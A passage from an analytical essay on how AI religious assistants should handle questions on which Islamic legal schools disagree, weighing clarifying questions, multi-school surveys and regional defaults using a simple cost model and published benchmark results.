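Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that asking is better when

k(1 − p)(1 + L) > c.

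The left side is the chance that the immediate ruling was wrong and the person can correct it, multiplied by the value of the correction. That value is 1 + L, because the person gains a right answer and avoids a wrong one.

Suppose that 60% of people can name a school (k = 0.6), a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (L = 1), and an extra turn does a tenth as much harm (c = 0.1).

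| Chance that the immediate ruling is right (p) | Gain from asking, before the cost of the turn | Ask? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | Yes, narrowly |
| 0.98 | 0.024 | No |
| 1 | 0 | No |

Asking breaks even when p is about 0.92. Where every school agrees, as on salmon, an accurate ruling is certain to fit the person's school (p = 1), so asking isn't justified, however small the inconvenience. The same is true if the person has already mentioned their school.

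These values are illustrative, but Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) use the same scale in *When to Ask, When to Answer* to train a shopping assistant that must work out which item, such as a jacket, a customer means. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. Of the 2,483 requests in their test set, 69% need no question and 22% need exactly one, so an assistant that always asked would waste a turn on most requests.

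The harm from a wrong answer, L, varies a great deal between religious questions. At p = 0.98, asking is worthwhile once L exceeds about 7. Telling someone that they may marry without the bride's guardian could plausibly do that much harm if their school treats such a marriage as invalid. A wrong answer about eating lobster usually does less harm, though a Hanafi who believes that eating it is a sin may disagree.

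The value of k is also easy to misjudge. It should be the share of people who can name a school, counting only those for whom the immediate ruling is wrong, because the question helps nobody else. In Malaysia, most of this group would be non-Shafi'is, such as visiting Hanafis. People whose practice differs from that of everyone around them have probably had to learn their school's name, so k may be higher for this group than for the whole population.

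The value of p is higher if some users accept that a layperson's school is that of his mufti, because they may regard an accurate ruling from any school as good enough. If 60% of users follow the school that the system answers from, and half of the rest would accept its ruling anyway, p is 0.8. The gain from asking is then 0.24, which still exceeds the burden of the extra question.

The person's answer about their school can also apply to later questions. At p = 0.98, asking about the school isn't worthwhile for a single question, but if the person goes on to ask five disputed questions of that kind, the total gain is 0.12, just enough to justify asking. Keeping to one school throughout a conversation also lowers the risk of accidental talfiq.

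### Models rarely ask

Language models seldom ask clarifying questions unless someone tells them to. In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) found that early GPT-3 models could often tell when a trivia question was ambiguous but answered it anyway. The researchers added a step in which the model judged whether the question was ambiguous and asked for clarification only if it was. This improved accuracy on a mixture of clear and ambiguous questions. To discourage needless questions, they multiplied an answer's score by 0.8, a figure they call arbitrary, if the model had asked about something already clear.

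Later models showed the same pattern. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten GPT, Claude and Qwen models on a sample of 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of which annotators had labelled ambiguous. Most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether each one was ambiguous. In a separate test where they were given the questions to answer, the models typically answered directly more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, on up to about 5% of ambiguous questions.

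Su and Cardie suggest that training causes the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it. In their explanation, training rewards replies that human raters find useful, and models learn not to express doubt if doing so is not rewarded. Their experiment measures the gap but does not test this explanation.

When they repeated the tests with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt, the models answered better but asked even less often. This is a concern for religious assistants that retrieve texts before answering. A search for "lobster halal" might return one clear Hanafi fatwa, and if the effect carries over, the model would treat the question as settled.

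The study is limited evidence about questions like "May I eat lobster?" Its newest model, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and current models may behave differently. The ambiguity in its questions is also mostly in the wording, as in "Who was the president?", which lacks a year. The lobster question is clearly worded, and the missing fact is about the person asking. None of the study's six named types of ambiguity covers missing facts about the user, although one covers an unspecified region. A model could plausibly be worse at noticing that such facts are missing.

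Telling a model to ask whenever it detects ambiguity would not fix the problem either. Most of the models were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, and several labelled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous when they had no retrieved passages. Such an assistant would ask for the user's school even before answering a clear question, such as whether they may eat salmon.

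### Training a model to weigh the cost

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to choose between giving one answer, giving several answers and asking a clarifying question. The model's score is its accuracy minus a penalty for each question and for each word of the final answer, both set in the prompt. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it is expected to raise accuracy by more than the penalty for a question. This is the rule derived above, with the gain measured as accuracy. A longer answer that covers several readings is worthwhile if the gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty for the extra words.

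Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, by having it converse with a second model that played the user and knew which meaning of the question it intended. For each question and pair of penalties, they sampled many conversations, found the sequence of actions with the best average score and trained the model on good examples of it. They used trivia questions and questions about company finances. The finance results, averaged over all the penalties, show what is wrong with doing the same thing every time.

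| Policy on finance questions | Score on ambiguous questions | Score on clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Always ask first | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Always give several answers | −21.4 | −4.0 |
| Trained to weigh the costs | 54.3 | 65.7 |

Always asking was slightly better than always answering on ambiguous questions and much worse on clear ones. The trained model did best on both, partly because the training also improved its answers. The very low scores for giving several answers depend heavily on the penalties the researchers chose, including a very large penalty for length, so they are weak evidence of how well giving several answers would suit someone asking about lobster.

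On the trivia questions, the trained model asked in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking and in 18% when the penalty was 20 points out of 100. Larger models that relied only on the prompt adjusted less well. As the penalty rose, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, going from 24% to 50%, while Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, going from 34% to 22%. These rates are far above the 5% that Su and Cardie found. The models and prompts differ, but a prompt that offers asking as an option, as this one did, probably makes a model much more willing to ask.

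The trained model was still unreliable on individual questions. When a higher penalty for asking changed the best action, the model made the correct change 45% of the time on trivia and 62% on finance.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy took a different approach, which may suit a religious assistant better. At each turn, a language model writes both a question and an answer, and a small trained component chooses which to send. Only that component learns from the rewards. They report that it chose the right number of questions more consistently than two standard training methods. A developer could adjust this component without altering the model that writes the rulings.

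In both studies, the simulated user always knows the answer to the question, which is equivalent to setting k to 1. Real people who ask about lobster may not know which school they follow.

### People who cannot name a school

Many Muslims have learned to pray and eat as their families do without learning the name of a school. This is the most serious objection to asking, because the question is useless if the person can't answer it. But under the rule, with p = 0.70 and the other values as before, asking is still worthwhile as long as more than one person in six can name a school.

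"I don't have one" is also a useful reply. Under Rahman's exception, people who have not yet chosen a school may accept a Shafi'i ruling on lobster. The formula above leaves this out, so it understates the value of asking. However, someone who has always practised as a Hanafi without knowing the word may give the same reply, and the exception does not clearly cover them.

The system can instead ask where the person's family comes from, which is easier to answer. Suppose that 95% of people can say, and that knowing this raises the chance of a correct ruling from 0.70 to 0.90. The gain is 0.95 × 0.20 × 2, or 0.38, slightly more than the 0.36 from asking for the school. An easy question that only roughly indicates the school can therefore be as useful as asking for the school directly, since many people don't know it.

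Asking about origin and asking about residence serve different purposes, though. A Pakistani living in Malaysia probably learned Hanafi practice at home, so the family's origin is the better guide to their school. But some scholars give weight to where a person lives now, as Ibn 'Uthaymin did in his argument about the smoker on IslamQA.info. Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's official fatwa body, considers residence for another reason. Its *An introduction to the fiqh of Muslim minorities* explains that the circumstances of Muslims in non-Muslim countries can compel a mufti to depart from his school's established opinion.

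Family practice is often the easiest thing to ask about, as with rice at Passover. Asking "Does your family avoid shellfish?" would separate many Hanafis from many Shafi'is without mentioning a school. But family practice carries less authority in Islamic law than in Jewish law, and a family may avoid lobster because it is expensive. The reply is therefore only evidence of the person's school, so the system should say which school it has inferred so that the person can correct it.

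A Shia user may need to answer a second question, about their marja', on points where the leading jurists differ.

### Delay

A person holding a menu may not want to answer a follow-up question, especially through a voice assistant, and some people will close the chat rather than reply. Both problems raise c, the burden of the extra turn. At p = 0.70, asking remains worthwhile until c exceeds about a third of the value of a right answer, so it can be worthwhile even if it irritates the person a fair amount.

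In one message, the system can give a provisional answer and ask which school the person follows. The person can then act at once and reply only if they want to. If someone asks about eating lobster, the system might advise them not to for now and explain that some schools allow it. No single act satisfies every school on reciting the Fatiha, but a provisional answer could still recommend reciting it, because reciting it when one shouldn't is a less serious mistake than omitting it when one should recite.

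People may read the first sentence of a combined message and stop. If half of those who could have corrected a wrong provisional answer never do, the gain at p = 0.70 falls from 0.36 to 0.18. A combined message also loses the advantage of asking first, because the person names their school after seeing that some schools say yes. But people who are content with the first answer don't need an extra turn. The assistant that Berant and colleagues trained had to choose one action at a time, so their results do not show how well a combined message works.

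A provisional answer makes most sense when the person is in a hurry and a mistake would be minor. Someone planning a wedding has time to say which school they follow, and a mistake would be much more serious.

### Privacy and tone

Someone who asks whether lobster is halal has already hinted at their religion. Naming a school reveals more, including whether they are Sunni or Shia, and revealing that can be dangerous in some places. If the system remembers the answer, it doesn't have to ask again in later conversations, but it also keeps a record of the person's school. The person should choose whether it does this.

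The system can also ask for less information. To answer a question about eating lobster, it needs to know only whether the person follows either the Hanafi or Ja'fari school, or one of the other three. A person who replies "one of the first two" gets the right ruling without revealing whether they are Sunni or Shia. This works only where the rulings group Sunni and Shia schools together. A user who is worried about disclosure should be free to skip the question and receive a conditional answer.

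A recent convert may also hear "Which madhhab do you follow?" as a test, with the suggestion that a proper Muslim would know. Someone who rejects schools and follows the Qur'an and Sunna directly may hear it as an attempt to make them join one. *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* tells the mufti to be gentle and patient with a questioner who has difficulty understanding. Here, people are more likely to take the question well if the AI system briefly explains that its answer depends on which school or authority they follow.

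The question should also leave room for someone who is not asking for themselves. A student writing an essay may want a comparison of the schools, but a question about "your school" doesn't give them an opening to say so. To allow for all of these people, the AI could say, "The schools differ on lobster. Is this for yourself, and if so, do you follow a particular school or scholar? It's fine if you're not sure."

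## Setting out what each school says

By listing each school's ruling, an AI system can answer the lobster question without asking or guessing which school the user follows. "You may eat it" is right for a Shafi'i but wrong for a Hanafi, while "the Shafi'i school allows it" is true for every user.

When an answer lists each school's ruling, people who know their school can find the one that applies to them. A Hanafi visitor to Malaysia can leave the lobster and a Shafi'i host can eat it, both relying on the same answer without saying which school they follow. If someone has heard from a colleague that lobster is lawful and from a grandmother that it is forbidden, they learn that each was probably reporting their own school accurately, whereas a single ruling would have made one of them look mistaken.

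A survey answer also works fairly well when the system does not know why the person asked. *Fanar Sadiq Bench*, a set of labelled user queries, includes a question about the main differences between the four Sunni schools. Two annotators labelled it general knowledge and a third labelled it a request for a ruling. A survey is a reasonable reply in either case.

A survey's neutrality depends on which schools it includes. Three of the four Sunni schools permit lobster, and the Hanafi school does not. Adding the Ja'fari school, which also does not permit it, makes the count three to two. The count should not matter to a Hanafi, because a school's ruling doesn't change when other schools outnumber it, but people reading a list are tempted to count.

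### How Fanar-Sadiq handles disagreement

One part of Fanar-Sadiq, an assistant that Abbas and colleagues built for questions about Islam, sets out what each school says. The assistant's inheritance calculator covers Sunni law and applies fixed rules, so no language model does the arithmetic. It first gives certain heirs the fixed shares that the Qur'an specifies, then passes the remainder to relatives on the father's side in order of priority. If the fixed shares add up to more than the estate, it reduces them in proportion. If no such relative can take the surplus, it returns the surplus to the heirs.

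The schools disagree about some of these steps, including whether a husband or wife shares in a returned surplus. Suppose a man leaves $80,000, a wife, one daughter and no other heirs. The wife's fixed share is one eighth and the daughter's is one half, so three eighths remain. If spouses do not share in the surplus, the daughter takes all of it and the wife receives $10,000. If the wife and daughter share it in proportion to their fixed shares, the wife receives $16,000.

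In disputed cases the calculator returns a separate distribution for each position, such as one for the Hanafi school and one for the majority of jurists, and notes that the schools differ. It doesn't need to know the user's school, and the paper describes no step in which the system asks for it. This works well for someone who wants to know how an estate might be divided. But a family can divide an estate only once, so somebody still has to choose between the rules, and in this example the widow and the daughter now each know which rule would give them more money.

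Abbas and colleagues compared the calculator's output with inheritance fatwas from IslamWeb. GPT-5, as the judge, found a match in 802 of 883 cases (91%), and in 747 of 884 (85%) in a repeat test with a different set-up. Each fatwa shows how one mufti would divide the estate, so these figures are weak evidence about the calculator's distributions for other schools.

Questions about food and prayer go to another module, which searches a library of religious texts and fatwas and by default passes up to 12 documents to a language model. The prompt instructs the model to state the scope of the ruling and its assumptions, to separate the ruling from the evidence, and to acknowledge uncertainty when sources conflict. Abbas and colleagues do not mention asking users which school they follow or using a fixed list of schools to cover. The answer on lobster therefore depends heavily on which documents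 the search returns. The model can report the disagreement if the documents come from several schools, but if all 12 are Hanafi, they may not mention that other schools allow lobster. The search can favour a variety of sources, but this helps only if the sources belong to different schools.

An instruction to acknowledge uncertainty also suits disputes between schools poorly. The Hanafi and Shafi'i schools each have a settled ruling on lobster, so a reply that calls the matter uncertain because scholars differ could leave a Hanafi less sure of their own school's rule. The instruction to state the scope is more useful here, because a model that follows it should write "forbidden in the Hanafi school" and not just "forbidden".

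The layout of the answer also matters. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a report on the wider platform, lists the parts of a legal answer as Ruling, Evidence, Explanation and Notes. This layout could easily leave the other schools in the notes, below a ruling that the user has already acted on. The assistant interprets follow-up messages in context, so a user who suspects a disagreement can ask, "And for Hanafis?"

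For zakat, by contrast, the system applies only one view. People owe zakat on their money only if they have more than a minimum amount, which the calculator sets at the value of 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver, whichever is lower. Abbas and colleagues chose the lower figure because more people then have to pay, which benefits the poor. The silver figure is lower unless a gram of silver costs more than a seventh as much as a gram of gold. A user whose scholar uses the gold figure may therefore be given an amount to pay when, by that scholar's view, they owe nothing.

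### People who cannot pick out their line

A survey can leave people who don't know their school as unable to act as before. Someone asking about lobster may see two prohibitions and three permissions, with no basis for choosing between them. They may leave the lobster or ask someone else. They may also pick the most lenient ruling because they are hungry, and a survey makes this very easy by putting all the permissions in one message.

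Rahman would object to setting out what each school says, but Ibn al-Humam would object much less. The maxim that a layperson's school is that of his mufti doesn't clearly apply here, because no scholar has answered a person who picks a ruling from a list.

### Getting every line right

A survey also gives the system more chances to make a mistake. A survey of the four Sunni schools has to state four rulings correctly and attribute each to the right school, while an answer from the Hanafi school alone has to state only one.

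In *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models on the rulings of named schools. They wrote four-option multiple-choice questions in Arabic from a standard reference work, al-Jaziri's *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools*. In one question, the model had to pick the Shafi'i position on praying the five daily prayers in congregation. The correct answer is that it is a communal obligation, and the wrong options include the Maliki and Hanbali positions.

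Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall score. It answered 89.7% of the Hanafi questions correctly, 88.9% of the Maliki, 92.2% of the Shafi'i and 87.1% of the Hanbali. If its errors on the four schools were independent, the chance of getting all four rulings right on a given topic would be

0.897 × 0.889 × 0.922 × 0.871 ≈ 0.64.

So a model that is right about nine times in ten on each school would produce a faultless survey less than two times in three. But the same error rates could give a wide range of results. If the errors never fell on the same topic, the error rates would add up to 42%, and 58% of surveys would be faultless. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, 87% of surveys would be faultless, the same as the model's score on the school it gets wrong most often.

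| Model | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali | All four right if errors are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 88.9% | 92.2% | 87.1% | 64% | 58–87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 82.4% | 85.6% | 87.6% | 52% | 40–82% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 83.7% | 38% | 15–76% |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 71.9% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 81.5% | 37% | 12–72% |

The errors are probably not independent. Abdelaal and colleagues report that models sometimes give another school's ruling when the question names a school. A model that swaps the Hanafi and Maliki rulings gets two lines wrong with one mistake. Obscure topics are also likely to cause errors on several schools at once. When errors cluster in some surveys, more of the other surveys are entirely correct, so the true figure for Gemini 3 Flash could be well above 64%. But the scores probably include points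 on which schools agree, and models may do worse on the disputed points where a survey is needed.

The benchmark also has questions about where the schools agree and differ, which is closer to what a survey requires. However, the results on these questions are unreliable. The paper's text gives the best model's accuracy as 76.7%, but its detailed results show 80.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 82.9% for three other models. The detailed scores also differ by multiples of about 2.9 percentage points, which suggests that they come from roughly 35 questions rather than the 780 the paper describes.

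Giving the model a reliable book reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. To build the benchmark, Abdelaal and colleagues had three OpenAI models extract the rulings from al-Jaziri's text and a fourth check them against it, including whether each ruling was under the right school. Only 85% of the extractions passed at the first attempt. A professor of comparative jurisprudence at al-Azhar later reviewed 213 of the finished questions and rejected three for factual errors, two of them because they attributed a ruling to the wrong school.

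Many users, though, need only their own school's line to be right, so the chance that all four are right is the wrong measure for them. A Shafi'i who reads only the Shafi'i line faces an error rate of about 8% with Gemini 3 Flash, regardless of errors in the Hanbali line. They would face roughly the same risk if the system asked for their school and gave them one ruling. Errors in the other lines mainly hurt people who don't know their school. If such a person is looking for any school that allows lobster, one false "allowed" is enough to mislead them.

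### Writing the rulings out

Multiple-choice scores probably overstate what the models know, because a model only has to recognise the right ruling among four and can guess. If Gemini 3 Flash knows some of the answers and picks at random on the rest, its scores imply that it knows between 83% and 90% of the rulings for each school, and the figure for all four schools falls from 64% to 55%. The test also put the models at a disadvantage, because they had to reply with a single letter and had no room to reason. A model that can think and search before it writes may recover some of the loss.

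In 2025, Atif and colleagues tested the written answers of models that are now well out of date. Their dataset, FiqhQA, has 120 questions on worship, marriage and divorce. Each question is in Arabic and English and has a reference answer for each of the four Sunni schools, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. The prompts named the school. GPT-4o then graded each answer as fully correct, partly correct or wrong. The table gives the share of fully correct answers, first in English and then in Arabic.

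| Model | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56 / 30% | 37 / 26% | 41 / 29% | 49 / 28% | 46 / 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 / 31% | 34 / 17% | 36 / 28% | 42 / 26% | 41 / 26% |
| Fanar | 35 / 31% | 35 / 23% | 42 / 28% | 35 / 29% | 37 / 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 / 6% | 18 / 7% | 24 / 2% | 24 / 8% | 24 / 6% |
| Allam | 27 / 11% | 22 / 7% | 21 / 11% | 26 / 7% | 24 / 9% |
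| Aya Expanse 8B | 15 / 6% | 11 / 10% | 14 / 5% | 21 / 7% | 15 / 7% |

Every model did worse in Arabic, although the source was an Arabic encyclopedia and the English questions were translations. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on Hanafi law in English. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because the web has more Hanafi material. But they say they know the Hanafi school best and corrected several of its entries, so more accurate reference answers might explain part of the difference.

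GPT-4o's results on both tests give a rough idea of how a model does when it has to write an answer instead of choosing one. In Arabic, it chose the right option for 76% to 84% of IslamicMMLU's questions, depending on the school, but wrote fully correct answers to 26% to 30% of FiqhQA's. The tests differ in their questions and standards, so the gap does not measure the effect of writing alone. Most of the written answers that fell short were partly correct, and only 19% were wrong. An answer could be marked down for leaving something out or even for adding relevant information.

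A partly correct statement of a school's position can still mislead someone. If the system writes that Malikis recite the Fatiha behind the imam but leaves out that they do so only when he recites inaudibly, a Maliki who follows it will recite at the wrong time in some of the daily prayers.

The schools can also use the same technical term differently. Atif and colleagues note that *wajib* has a special meaning in Hanafi law, whereas in the other schools it is equivalent to *fard*, an obligation. A survey that lists an act as "wajib" in two schools may therefore suggest an agreement that doesn't exist. It would be safer to describe plainly what happens if the person omits the act.

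FiqhQA gives limited evidence about disputed questions. It includes disagreements such as the funeral prayer for an absent person, but Atif and colleagues don't report how many of the 120 questions divide the schools, or give separate scores for those that do. Where the schools agree, a model that knows one ruling can get all four answers right. Abdelaal and colleagues also criticise the dataset because a single language model generated its answers. That model, GPT-4o, was also one of the six tested, although people checked the answers it wrote for the dataset.

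### Leaving a line blank

The system can leave out of its survey any ruling it is unsure of. For example, it can give the Hanafi and Shafi'i rulings and say that it doesn't know the Maliki one, and readers from the first two schools lose nothing. To do this, the model must be able to tell when it is likely to be wrong.

Atif and colleagues tested this ability on a tenth of their questions, or 12 for each school in each language. They told the three best models to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, and that they would go to jail for a mistake. A stricter prompt added more warnings.

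In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the questions under the first prompt and got only about 1% wrong. In English, it declined 20% and got 40% wrong. GPT-4o declined no English questions under that prompt and got about 45% wrong. Fanar's results were the strangest, because in English it declined 25% of the questions under the first prompt but only 4% under the stricter one, where it got 54% wrong. In Arabic, the stricter prompt led it to decline 84%.

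With so few questions, one answer moves these figures by about two points, but the differences between languages are far larger. One of these models might have left a survey of the schools nearly blank in Arabic and given confident wrong answers in English. Newer models may judge their own knowledge better, but a developer who wants to rely on a model to leave a line blank when it doesn't know a school's position would need to test this separately for each school and language.

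### The conditional answer

A small change in wording makes a survey easier to act on. For lobster, the system could write:

> The Hanafi and Ja'fari schools don't allow it, but the Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools do. If you don't know which school you follow, you can avoid it without breaking any school's rule.

The first two sentences contain the same facts as the survey, but they tie each ruling to people who already follow that school, so the answer looks less like a menu. The system should not then end with "choose whichever you prefer", which would present as optional a ruling that binds many Hanafis.

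The third sentence gives a ruling to people who can't name their school, which a bare survey does not. With the values used earlier to compare asking with answering at once, and a 70% chance that the immediate ruling is right, asking is worth 0.66. A conditional answer that helps only the 60% of people who can name a school is worth 0.60, minus the burden of reading the extra lines. If the third sentence gives the others the same ruling they would have received after saying "I don't know", the value is 0.76 minus that burden. The conditional answer is then better than asking whenever reading two more lines is less trouble than replying to a question, as is usually the case for the question about lobster.

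The Fatiha takes more words:

> In the Shafi'i school, you recite the Fatiha in every cycle, whether the imam recites aloud or silently. In the Hanafi school, you don't recite any Qur'an behind him. In the Maliki school, you listen when he recites aloud and recite when he recites silently. I'll check another school's ruling if you tell me which one you follow.

In the last sentence, the system leaves out rulings it hasn't checked and asks a question that only some users need to answer. But the answer is already about as long as someone can take in while walking into a mosque, even without the Shafi'i exception for latecomers. As the number of schools and circumstances grows, a conditional answer becomes too long to be useful, and it is better to ask for the person's school first.

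When several rulings apply to one act, a system can group them by school so that a reader is less likely to mix them. Suppose someone asks what a valid marriage requires. If the system gives every school's rule on the guardian, then on the witnesses, then on the dower, the reader could pick the most convenient rule each time and assemble al-Maziri's marriage, which no school accepts. Grouped by school, the answer would begin, "If you are Hanafi, you need witnesses and a minimum dower, but an adult woman doesn't need a guardian." Each school's entry then describes a marriage that the school would accept on these three points.

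Some people get little from a conditional answer, however well the system writes it. A Muslim who rejects the schools and follows the Qur'an and Sunna directly fits none of the conditions and would want to see the proofs. A Shia user needs a separate condition for each marja' on points where the leading jurists differ. A recent convert may not fit any condition either, and may think the list means they must join a school before they can act.

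Answering people who don't know their school is still the largest difficulty. If they ask about lobster, they can follow the last sentence of the answer and avoid eating it. But if they ask about the Fatiha, they get three conflicting instructions just before a prayer, and the system cannot add a sentence that satisfies every school.

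## Answering from the region's school

Under a regional default, the system estimates where the person lives and answers from the school that predominates there. This gives an instruction even to people who cannot name their school, and even on questions where the schools disagree, such as whether to recite the Fatiha behind the imam. The system would tell a worshipper in Istanbul to stay silent, which is the Hanafi rule, and a worshipper in Kuala Lumpur to recite, which is the Shafi'i rule.

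### Why a person's surroundings are a good guide

Most Muslims learn to pray by copying their parents and the people next to them in the mosque. Someone who grew up in a Hanafi town has probably followed Hanafi rules for years, even if they have never heard the word, so a Hanafi answer fits the rest of their practice. Answering from the region's school also protects them from accidental talfiq, because every answer comes from one school.

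The default also matches what a nearby scholar would probably say. If a layperson's school is that of his mufti, as the maxim goes, then people who asked the local mufti would take on his school by asking. Malik's refusal to have his law book imposed on the whole empire also supports answering from the region's school. It is less certain how many people consult someone local. Tsourlaki (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence on Sunni Islam's Fatwa Issuance in Dubai and Egypt*, surveyed 55 Sunni Muslims through Facebook, and only about 10% said they got fatwas from their local imam.

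Shared practice has some value of its own. Worshippers stand in rows behind one imam, families begin and end Ramadan together, and a marriage has to satisfy a registrar and both families. If the religious court in Kuala Lumpur applies Shafi'i law, a woman there gains little from learning that Hanafi law would let her marry without a guardian. Shared practice is a strong reason to answer from the region's school when other people must recognise the act, but a weak one when the act affects only the person doing it, such as eating lobster.

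Al-Harrasi and 'Iyad forbade people to follow a school merely because their family or neighbours did, so they would object to answering from the region's school. A defender can reply that the system is only guessing which school the person already follows. That reply works for people who live where they grew up, but if the person is a recent convert with no school, the system is choosing one for them based on where they live.

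### Countries with an official school

Malaysia has the most explicit rule. Under the Administration of Islamic Law (Federal Territories) Act 1993, which covers Kuala Lumpur, the mufti ordinarily follows the accepted Shafi'i view. He may follow one of the other three Sunni schools if that view would harm the public interest, and use his own judgement if none of the four schools offers a suitable view. A fatwa published in the official gazette binds Muslims who live in the territory, but they may depart from it in matters of personal observance where Islamic law allows. This exception roughly separates personal choices, such as whether to eat lobster, from matters such as marriage.

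Morocco's 2004 Family Code refers judges to the Maliki school and to independent reasoning on points the Code does not cover. Oman's state mufti follows the Ibadi school, which is neither Sunni nor Shia and is not one of the five schools discussed so far. A system limited to those five would have no correct default for much of Oman.

Turkey's Supreme Council of Religious Affairs, part of the state's Presidency of Religious Affairs, issues the country's official religious answers. These are advice, because Turkey's courts apply secular law. *Content Analysis of AI's Responses to Family-Related Religious Questions* (Yiğit and Şimşek, 2025) reports that the Council generally answers from the Hanafi school, mentions other views where it sees a need, and explains its choice. For example, the Council notes in a fatwa on milk kinship that Shafi'is and Hanbalis require five separate feedings. Milk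 kinship is the bond that breastfeeding creates between a child and the woman's family, and it bars marriage between them.

An official body's rulings can differ from those in its school's older books. The Council holds that a marriage made under threat is invalid because it lacks consent, but classical Hanafi jurists generally treated such a marriage as binding. A system that relied on a classical Hanafi manual for this question would contradict Turkey's muftis.

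The region's school may not settle new questions. In *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, Jana (2026) collected 14 published fatwas on yoga. By Jana's account, the Indonesian and Singaporean bodies allow yoga purely as exercise and Malaysia's national council is more restrictive, although Muslims in all three countries are mostly Shafi'i. For such questions, a regional default has to follow a named institution's ruling, so the system must know that ruling.

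Jana tested this knowledge in June 2025 by asking GPT-4o, now an old model, for each body's or scholar's position by name. It got six of the 14 right. In one case it found no fatwa from the Jamiatul Ulama South Africa and inferred a permissive one from Malaysian and Indonesian rulings, although the South African body had published a prohibition. The score is a little harsh, because Jana marked GPT-4o wrong for reporting that Egypt's Dar al-Ifta and IslamWeb permit purely physical yoga, which is close to Jana's own summaries of those two fatwas.

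### Local custom in Jewish law

The Mishnah, the earliest code of rabbinic law, requires in its chapters on Passover that people follow their town's custom on whether to work on the morning before the festival. A traveller between towns with different customs had to keep the strict customs of both, and was not to depart from local practice in a way that would cause a quarrel. Later authorities held that someone who moves permanently takes on the customs of the new place, while someone who intends to return home keeps the strict customs of the old one.

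Location matters in Jewish law, but only together with whether the person plans to stay, which a system can't tell from a phone's location. Location matters even less for whether someone may eat rice at Passover, because whole communities moved and took their customs with them. In a city with both Ashkenazi and Sephardi synagogues, a system has no single local custom to apply.

### What state fatwa chatbots answer from

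Government bodies have built fatwa services, which could apply an official school. Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched one called Virtual Ifta in October 2019. Gulf News' *Dubai launches ‘world’s first’ Artificial Intelligence fatwa service* (2019) says it covered over 200 questions about prayer, and *Cyber-Sheikh*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, says it could handle only simple questions of that kind. The version that Tsourlaki examined also covered zakat, ritual purity and worship more generally. As the user typed, it offered stored questions with similar words. The user picked the closest one and received a ready-made fatwa. By March 2022 the department had taken the service offline.

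The fatwa depended on the wording of the question, so a Hanafi and a Maliki who picked the same stored question got the same reply. It is hard to establish which school that reply came from. The Maliki school is a reasonable guess because it is traditional in Dubai, but the department could have drawn on others. The school matters to many people there, because South Asian migrants, many of them Hanafi, make up a large part of the city's population.

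Ahmad lists two other official services. The UAE Fatwa Council's chatbot answers common questions from a fixed official collection. Saudi authorities have placed mobile robots in Mecca's Grand Mosque complex that answer pilgrims in several languages and can connect them to a human scholar by video. Users can tell from an institution's name whom to hold responsible, but not necessarily which school an answer follows. Location is a very poor guide to a person's school in the Grand Mosque, where pilgrims arrive from every country. A Saudi default would usually be Hanbali, and most Muslims are not, so the video link is a sensible addition.

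Al-Azhar's fatwa centre in Cairo announced an AI system in January 2020, and its staff told Tsourlaki that they planned to offer it in Arabic, English, Urdu, Spanish and other languages. The system was not yet running when Tsourlaki wrote. To answer questions in Urdu, the staff would have to decide whether "the region" means Egypt or the place where the reader lives.

### Lobster in Turkey and in London

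Suppose someone writing from Turkey asks whether they may eat lobster. The regional default is the Hanafi ruling, which forbids it. But many of Turkey's Kurdish citizens are Shafi'i, and their school allows lobster.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 people who ask from Turkey are Hanafi and 20 are Shafi'i, though the real proportions may differ. A national Hanafi default gives the 20 Shafi'is the wrong ruling. Suppose also that ten of the Shafi'is and three of the Hanafis live in the largely Kurdish south-east. If the system uses the Shafi'i ruling there, 13 people get the wrong ruling: the three Hanafis in the south-east and the ten Shafi'is in Istanbul and other western cities. More precise location data reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them, because people move within countries as well as between them.

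A Shafi'i in Turkey only misses a meal because of this mistake, but the same default could do real harm on other questions. Hanafi law treats a single breastfeeding as enough to create milk kinship, so an AI that gives the Hanafi answer could tell two Shafi'is that they may not marry when their own school would let them.

The Fatiha is a harder case, because the more likely school may not give the better advice. If the system tells all 100 people to stay silent, the prayers of 20 Shafi'is are invalid. If it tells all of them to recite, 80 Hanafis do something their school dislikes. Silence is the better instruction only if an invalid prayer is less than four times as bad as a disliked act. A system that always picks the majority's school doesn't make this comparison.

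In London, location is a poor guide to a person's school. The city's Muslims include South Asian and Turkish Hanafis, Somali Shafi'is, North African Malikis, and Iraqi and Iranian Shia, as well as converts with no school. Hanafis are probably the largest group, but if they make up, say, 60 people in 100, a Hanafi default gives the other 40 the wrong ruling. The other arguments for a regional default are weaker there too. Britain has no official mufti, two mosques on one street may follow different schools, and the nearest scholar could belong to any school.

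### Location, language and wording

An AI system has a few clues to a person's school besides a direct statement, and each can mislead it.

| Clue | Where it helps | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
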